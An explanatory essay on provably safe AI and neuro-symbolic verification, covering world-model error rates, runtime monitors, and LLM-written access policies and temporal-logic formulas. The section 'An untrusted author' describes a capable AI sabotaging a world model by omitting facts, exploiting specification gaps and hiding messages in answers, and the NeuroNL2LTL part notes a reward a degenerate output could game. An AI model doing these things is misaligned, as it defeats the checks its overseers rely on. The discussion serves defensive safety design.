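Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second. The probability that the world model is wrong at least once within an hour is then up to 0.36 percent, 36 times the certified bound in the example above. They therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods and verifying them again before each extension. Shorter periods reduce the risk in each one, but the risks still add up over a long deployment.

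Someone also has to estimate ε from experience and testing, because the proof can't supply it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider these methods insufficient by themselves.

### Narrow domains and watchful monitors

Ammann recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Limiting the approach in this way answers much of the objection about complexity, because it excludes the hardest cases. But even a narrow domain depends on events outside it. Dalrymple notes that a pandemic lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a grid model that leaves out public health can be wrong about the grid.

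Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage. That is possible, but each application would need its own world model and its own audit. Securing power grids and software would also limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, even if nobody could prove anything about that system.

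The guarantee holds only if the world model matches the world, and monitoring tests whether it does. Software compares sensor readings with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although Hatfield-Dodds, who likes the idea, calls it pointless for anyone who really has one.

How much it helps to check the world model against sensor data depends on what the sensors measure and how much time is left. A sensor that measures tire grip could reveal the wet road before any pedestrian appears, and the car could slow down. A pedestrian who steps out 18 meters ahead also contradicts the world model, but by then the car can no longer stop. In one design that proponents favor, the verifier checks before every action that the backup system could still bring the car to safety. That check also needs a model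 of braking, and if the model assumes a dry road, the verifier will approve actions that the car can't recover from.

### An untrusted author

Errors in a world model may be deliberate as well as the honest mistakes covered by the objections so far. The approach is meant for AI systems that people can't trust, and a capable AI system may also write the world model. A system with harmful goals could omit the fact that makes a later harm possible. An auditor who finds 98 percent of ordinary errors may find far fewer of those designed to escape notice.

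Even if a world model's author is honest, the AI system under test can cause problems by finding gaps in the model, just as classical planners found missing preconditions. This could happen under ARIA's original plan, which was to train the system repeatedly until the verifier could prove it safe. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that specifications must be very accurate when an AI system is good at optimizing.

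Their safest suggestion for AI assistants is to train them only on mathematics and computer science, so that they know little about the outside world. That could work for an AI system that searches for proofs, whose mistakes the verifier catches anyway, but one that writes world models has to know about the world.

Ammann's post offers a defense against hidden messages in an AI system's answers. If a proof shows that only one answer is correct, the AI system can only give that answer or refuse, so it can't encode anything else. This defense doesn't work for world models, because many different ones fit the same observations.

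Dalrymple's original plan limited the modeling assistants to roughly human ability, while the AI system behind the gatekeeper could be far more capable. This limit, together with human review of every change, is the most direct answer to the objection. It works only if assistants of that level are trustworthy enough and can model the domain. Dickson doubts that they can model it. Human experts have worked on these modeling problems for decades, so Dickson expects that only superintelligent AI could solve them, and that it would arrive too late to help.

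AI has since become far more useful for formal work. Claude, for example, has written millions of lines of proof about open-source libraries. Most of this help has gone into proofs and software, where a verifier or a test can catch mistakes, rather than into models of people or ecosystems. In the revised plan, Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without being trusted blindly, but he leaves open how much they can help, because that depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

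## Where the neural part ends and the symbolic part begins

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. They are usually described as having a neural part that proposes candidate solutions and a symbolic part that accepts or rejects them. This description is less accurate when a language model also contributes to the formal model, because the verifier then reasons from neural output.

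### Kautz's types

Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, use "neuro-symbolic" for any approach that integrates neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Henry Kautz divided such systems into six types, four of which matter here, in a 2020 lecture later published as *The Third AI Summer* (2022). Kokel (2020) summarizes the lecture in *The 6 Types of Neuro-Symbolic Systems*.

| Arrangement | Example |
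|---|---|
| A symbolic program calls a neural network | AlphaGo, whose search program has neural networks evaluate positions in the game of Go |
| A neural network turns its input into symbols for a symbolic program | A language model that writes constraints for an SMT solver |
| A symbolic program supplies a neural network's training data | A network that learns from equations an algebra program has solved |
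| A neural network calls a symbolic program while it works | A chatbot that sends a calculation to an algebra program |

Kautz's research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, gives the aim as letting language models use formal reasoning tools, which is the arrangement in the last row.

These types describe which component calls or feeds which, but not who wrote the rules or whether anyone checked them against what people meant. A language model that writes constraints for a solver belongs to the same type whether or not experts have reviewed the constraints.

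Kambhampati and colleagues call the neuro-symbolic label an "undeserved badge" for a one-way pipeline from language model to solver because the two parts hardly interact, though the pipeline does qualify under Kautz's classification. In their own LLM-Modulo loop, the critics' feedback goes back to the language model. A tighter loop can produce better plans, but it makes the boundary between the neural and symbolic parts harder to draw, because the language model may also help to write the critics. In the one-way pipeline, all the neural errors at least enter at one point, the translation.

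Mensfelt and colleagues doubt that any program could formally verify such a translation, because what people mean is informal. In one of their examples, which seems to come close, a language model translates a story about a couple choosing between the opera and a football game into a logic program. Another program then queries it for the payoffs of all four combinations of choices and compares them with the correct payoffs. The comparison is exact, but only because a person had already made the same translation by hand and written down the correct payoffs in a form that a program can read.

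### Access rules with two kinds of critic

Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, expresses rules about who may do what to which resource. A rule for an AI agent that works with medical records might look like this:

```
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"writeRecord",
        resource)
unless { context.userConfirmed };
```

Before each action, a policy engine outside the language model evaluates the rules and allows or blocks the action. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline that writes such rules automatically:

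1. A program derives a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The schema lists the users, actions and data that the rules may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro writes rules based on the agent's instructions and the organization's policy documents.
3. A hard critic, built from Cedar's own tools, looks for syntax errors, violations of the schema, contradictions and vacuous rules.
4. A soft critic, which consists of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules express what the documents mean.
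5. The critics' objections go back to Gemini 3 Pro, which revises the rules.

Suppose the hospital requires confirmation from a doctor, and Gemini 3 Pro writes the rule above, which accepts confirmation from any user. The hard critic has no grounds for rejecting this rule. Only the soft critic, which is also a language model, can detect the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the soft critic's assessment counts. Its diagram ends the loop when both critics approve, while its text mentions only a quality threshold in the hard critic's step.

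Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on recorded runs of agents working with medical records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule policy for these tasks and programmed safeguards for 23 of the rules by hand. That team found no violations of the 23 rules in 300 ordinary runs with the safeguards in place, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of those runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to the pipeline's wider coverage of the policy.

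The block rate is weak evidence that the rules are faithful. The agents tried to change a record in 86 of the 300 runs, and Cedar blocked 85 of those, but a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 86. The blocks may still have been right. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change, and the recorded agents may have skipped those steps. But the study measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work, and Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules make an agent much less useful.

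Cedar's tools confirm that the rules fit the schema, and their checks found no contradictions or vacuity. The engine makes every decision according to those rules. All of this concerns only the Cedar text, and a language model's judgment is the basis for believing that the text matches the hospital's policy.

### SCOPE, a program that asks small language models

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a written policy into a Python program. The program's basic units, which they call predicates, are narrow questions that a small language model answers from a fixed set of options.

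One of their tasks concerns customer support. A chatbot should hand a conversation over to a human if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. A message that adds new information doesn't count. A program for this task could work as follows:

1. Ordinary code extracts the customer's messages.
2. For each message, a small language model decides whether it repeats an earlier request without adding anything.
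3. Ordinary code counts the repetitions and compares the total with the threshold.

The code counts perfectly, but the answers it counts come from a language model and can be wrong. Suppose the customer wrote ten messages and the model judges each one correctly with a probability of 97 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten judgments are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent. Some mistakes would not change the verdict, but the code can't correct the ones that would.

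Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program. It starts with the whole policy as a single question and splits the question up where the small language model answers unreliably. Other calls to Opus invent cases on which the program may depart from the policy. Opus also acts as the "teacher", which labels each case after reading the full policy. In older methods of generating programs, a sound verifier supplied such counterexamples. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that replacing it with a language model gives up formal guarantees. In return, SCOPE can handle policies that no solver accepts. If Opus misreads a clause in the same way when it writes the program, invents the cases and labels them, the process will not reveal the error.

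SCOPE's answers are unusually stable across runs. In one task, the program must identify which parts of a financial dashboard a user is referring to. Over five runs, two inexpensive language models that executed the program changed their answers on 5 to 7 percent of the test cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the whole task at once, changed theirs on 37 and 26 percent. Stability makes a system easier to audit, but stable answers can still be wrong.

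The boundary between code and language model also depends on which language model will run the program. The search generally produced programs with more predicates for weaker models than for stronger ones. For a task about auditing fitness advice, the search with Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a single predicate. That program is symbolic in form, but the language model makes the entire judgment, with 93 percent accuracy.

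Nobody has proved that any of these programs follows its policy. But the same predicate answers always lead to the same verdict, and a person can trace the verdict back to those answers.

### Verdicts that train the translator

NeuroNL2LTL translates technical requirements into linear temporal logic, whose operators include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". The requirement that a car must eventually brake whenever it detects an obstacle becomes

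G(obstacle → F brake).

In *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), a language model first writes the requirement in a restricted kind of English, such as "always, if obstacle, then eventually brake". A parser uses fixed rules to convert this into a temporal logic formula. Spot, a program for analyzing such formulas, then checks that at least one sequence of events satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. A repair module tries to fix formulas that fail.

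So far, this is a one-way pipeline with a filter at the end. But Quansah and Bonnah also use the results of the checks to train the language model. For an output s, the reward is

R(s) = α · [s parses] + β · [the formula is satisfiable and excludes something] − γ · (number of repairs),

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The original requirement does not appear in this reward. A language model that answered every requirement with "eventually, brake" would receive the full reward each time. What discourages this is the earlier stage of training, in which the language model learned from example translations.

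The reward still improved the translations. The table below combines the reported pass rates with the share of formulas equivalent to a reference formula.

| Outcome per 100 requirements | Without this reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the checks and matches the reference | 18 | 28 |
| Passes the checks but differs from the reference | 55 | 58 |
| Fails the checks | 27 | 14 |

The share of passing formulas that matched the reference rose from about 25 to 32 percent, so the language model learned more than how to produce well-formed formulas. But the number of passing formulas that did not match also rose slightly. The paper's separate classification of errors implies 52 such formulas per 100 requirements rather than 58. On either count, about two thirds of the formulas that passed differed from the reference.

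The most common of these mistakes was grouping the parts of a formula wrongly, such as writing (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is a tautology, so both pass Spot's checks. A language model larger than this one, which has 3 billion parameters, would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the checks would still miss the ones it made.

Spot has proved that each formula that passes can be satisfied and isn't always true, but these proofs concern only the formula itself. The conversion from restricted English is also exact, but it begins after the language model has produced the wording. Quansah and Bonnah state that the language model has no formal guarantee and that its output remains a proposal, which people may still need to review.

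### A logic whose facts come from a language model

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025), the language model supplies the truth values of atomic formulas, which are basic statements such as "America was discovered in 1492". Logicians define truth in a formal language through an interpretation, which assigns a value to every atomic formula, and fixed rules that determine the values of more complex statements. The reasoning program queries the model for the value of each atomic formula it needs.

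The language model answers two separate questions: whether it can verify the statement, and whether it can refute it. This allows four main results.

| | Cannot refute | Refutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifies** | Treated as true | Contradictory |
| **Cannot verify** | Unknown | Treated as false |

The language model could neither verify nor refute the date in the statement about America, because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had been there earlier. In tests with leading language models of the time, such as GPT-4o, about 30 percent of the results were contradictory. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not make every statement provable.

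The logic remains provably sound and complete. Its proof system can derive a conclusion from some premises exactly when the conclusion follows from them under every interpretation that a language model could supply.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires the language model's truth values to be stable but not correct. Ordinary soundness already covers every interpretation, meaning every fixed assignment of values to the atomic formulas. A language model might give different answers at different times, so the system stores its first result for each statement and reuses it. The stored results then form one such assignment. The theorem would also hold for a program that chose each value by coin toss and stored the outcome.

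The theorem guarantees that "a whale breathes through gills" follows from the premises "every fish breathes through gills" and "a whale is a fish." But if the language model mistakenly verifies that a whale is a fish, the reasoner will treat the conclusion as true, and the mistake will remain in the stored answer.

Allen and colleagues measured how well language models judge such statements, using 400 questions with proposed answers from each of two benchmarks. The stronger language models gave a definite verdict on about 59 percent of them. Their average F1 on those was 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.74 on the other, compared with 0.63 and 0.66 when they had to judge every answer with a single question. Newer language models would probably do better, but errors add up when a conclusion depends on several facts. The experiments covered only these judgments because nobody had yet built the complete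 reasoner.

### Inference that people can inspect

One position is that the distinction between neural and symbolic parts survives in all these systems, because inference still follows fixed rules that people can inspect. The clearest example is the logic of Allen and colleagues, who prove that the language model's involvement leaves the inference rules intact. The Cedar engine also applies the rules the same way every time, and an engineer can read them. Training a translator on Spot's verdicts does not undermine Spot either, because its verdict on a formula does not depend on the formula's source.

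SCOPE fits less well, because a person can read the Python code and see which predicate led to a verdict, but not why the small language model answered as it did. When the whole program is a single predicate, there is almost no symbolic inference to inspect.

The distinction is most useful to an engineer repairing a system. If the whale conclusion is wrong and the inference is sound, a premise or a stored answer must be wrong, and the engineer can check them one by one. When a language model produces the same conclusion in a single step, the engineer has much less evidence of where the error occurred.

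### Sound reasoning from wrong content

The opposing view is that the distinction misleads people, because the content decides whether an answer is right. A buyer who hears that a symbolic engine makes the decisions may assume they are correct. But the Cedar engine enforces a misread hospital rule as reliably as an accurate one, and the coin-tossing program would satisfy the theorem about Allen and colleagues' logic. NeuroNL2LTL is the strongest evidence for this view, since its checks work perfectly, yet most of the formulas that pass them differ from the reference.

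SCOPE shows that this view can go too far. With the small language model GPT-5.4 nano, direct prompting was right on 56 percent of the customer-support conversations. The better of two methods that only improved the prompt reached 61 percent. Splitting the task into smaller questions and combining the answers in code raised accuracy to 82 percent, and a rival method that also generates programs reached 86 percent. All of these methods used the same language model, so how a system organizes its inferences can greatly affect its accuracy.

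### Checked and trusted

A third position draws the line between what is checked and what is assumed to be correct, whichever component produced it. This line often differs from the one between neural and symbolic components. NeuroNL2LTL's formulas are neural output, but Spot verifies that they can be satisfied. SCOPE's Python code is symbolic, yet no verifier has established that it represents the policy. In the Cedar pipeline, an ordinary program derives the schema, but it will copy any error in a tool's description.

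Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, build a system around this line. AutoCedar also has a language model write Cedar policies, but it first constructs a target from small formal statements, each of which a reviewer compares with a sentence of the requirements. The target consists of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that the policy must not exceed. If F is a floor, C a ceiling for the same kind of request, and P the set of such requests that the policy allows, an SMT solver verifies that

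F ⊆ P ⊆ C.

In the running example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download any track that is not under embargo. If the policy omits the embargo, the solver finds a request that the policy allows but the ceiling does not. The language model then has to tighten the policy, because it cannot change the target.

The target's vocabulary still has to be taken on trust. For example, if "band member" is formalized as a role given to users, a member of any band could download the album, even if it belongs to another band. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect this mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it in the schema.

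AutoCedar finished 197 of 200 written requirements, and all 197 policies met their targets. Of these, 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the reference policy. In the other 19 cases, the reference policy did not meet the target, so no policy that met the target could have matched the reference. Every unfaithful target therefore led to a wrong policy, and about 10 percent of accepted policies (19 of 197) were wrong. The bound on the error rate allows the share of wrong policies to be lower than the share of unfaithful targets. In 17 of the 19 cases, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference policy denies, which is the more dangerous kind of error in access control.

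This result favors the line between checked and trusted, because that line correctly locates every error in the finished policies. The line is less informative about SCOPE, where nothing is formally verified and so everything falls on the trusted side. It also doesn't settle how to classify a language model that reviews another model's work. Cedar's soft critic may catch errors of meaning, but its approval is another judgment that the user has to trust. AutoCedar allows either a person or a language model to approve the target, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated it with human reviewers.

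This is still the most useful of the three positions for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, provided it comes with a measurement of the trusted part's reliability. In both NeuroNL2LTL and AutoCedar, the trusted part is the assumption that the formal text being verified means the right thing. About a third of NeuroNL2LTL's accepted formulas matched their references, compared with nine tenths of AutoCedar's accepted policies. The two tests differed in difficulty, and Vatsa and colleagues caution that their requirements were more explicit than real documents usually are.
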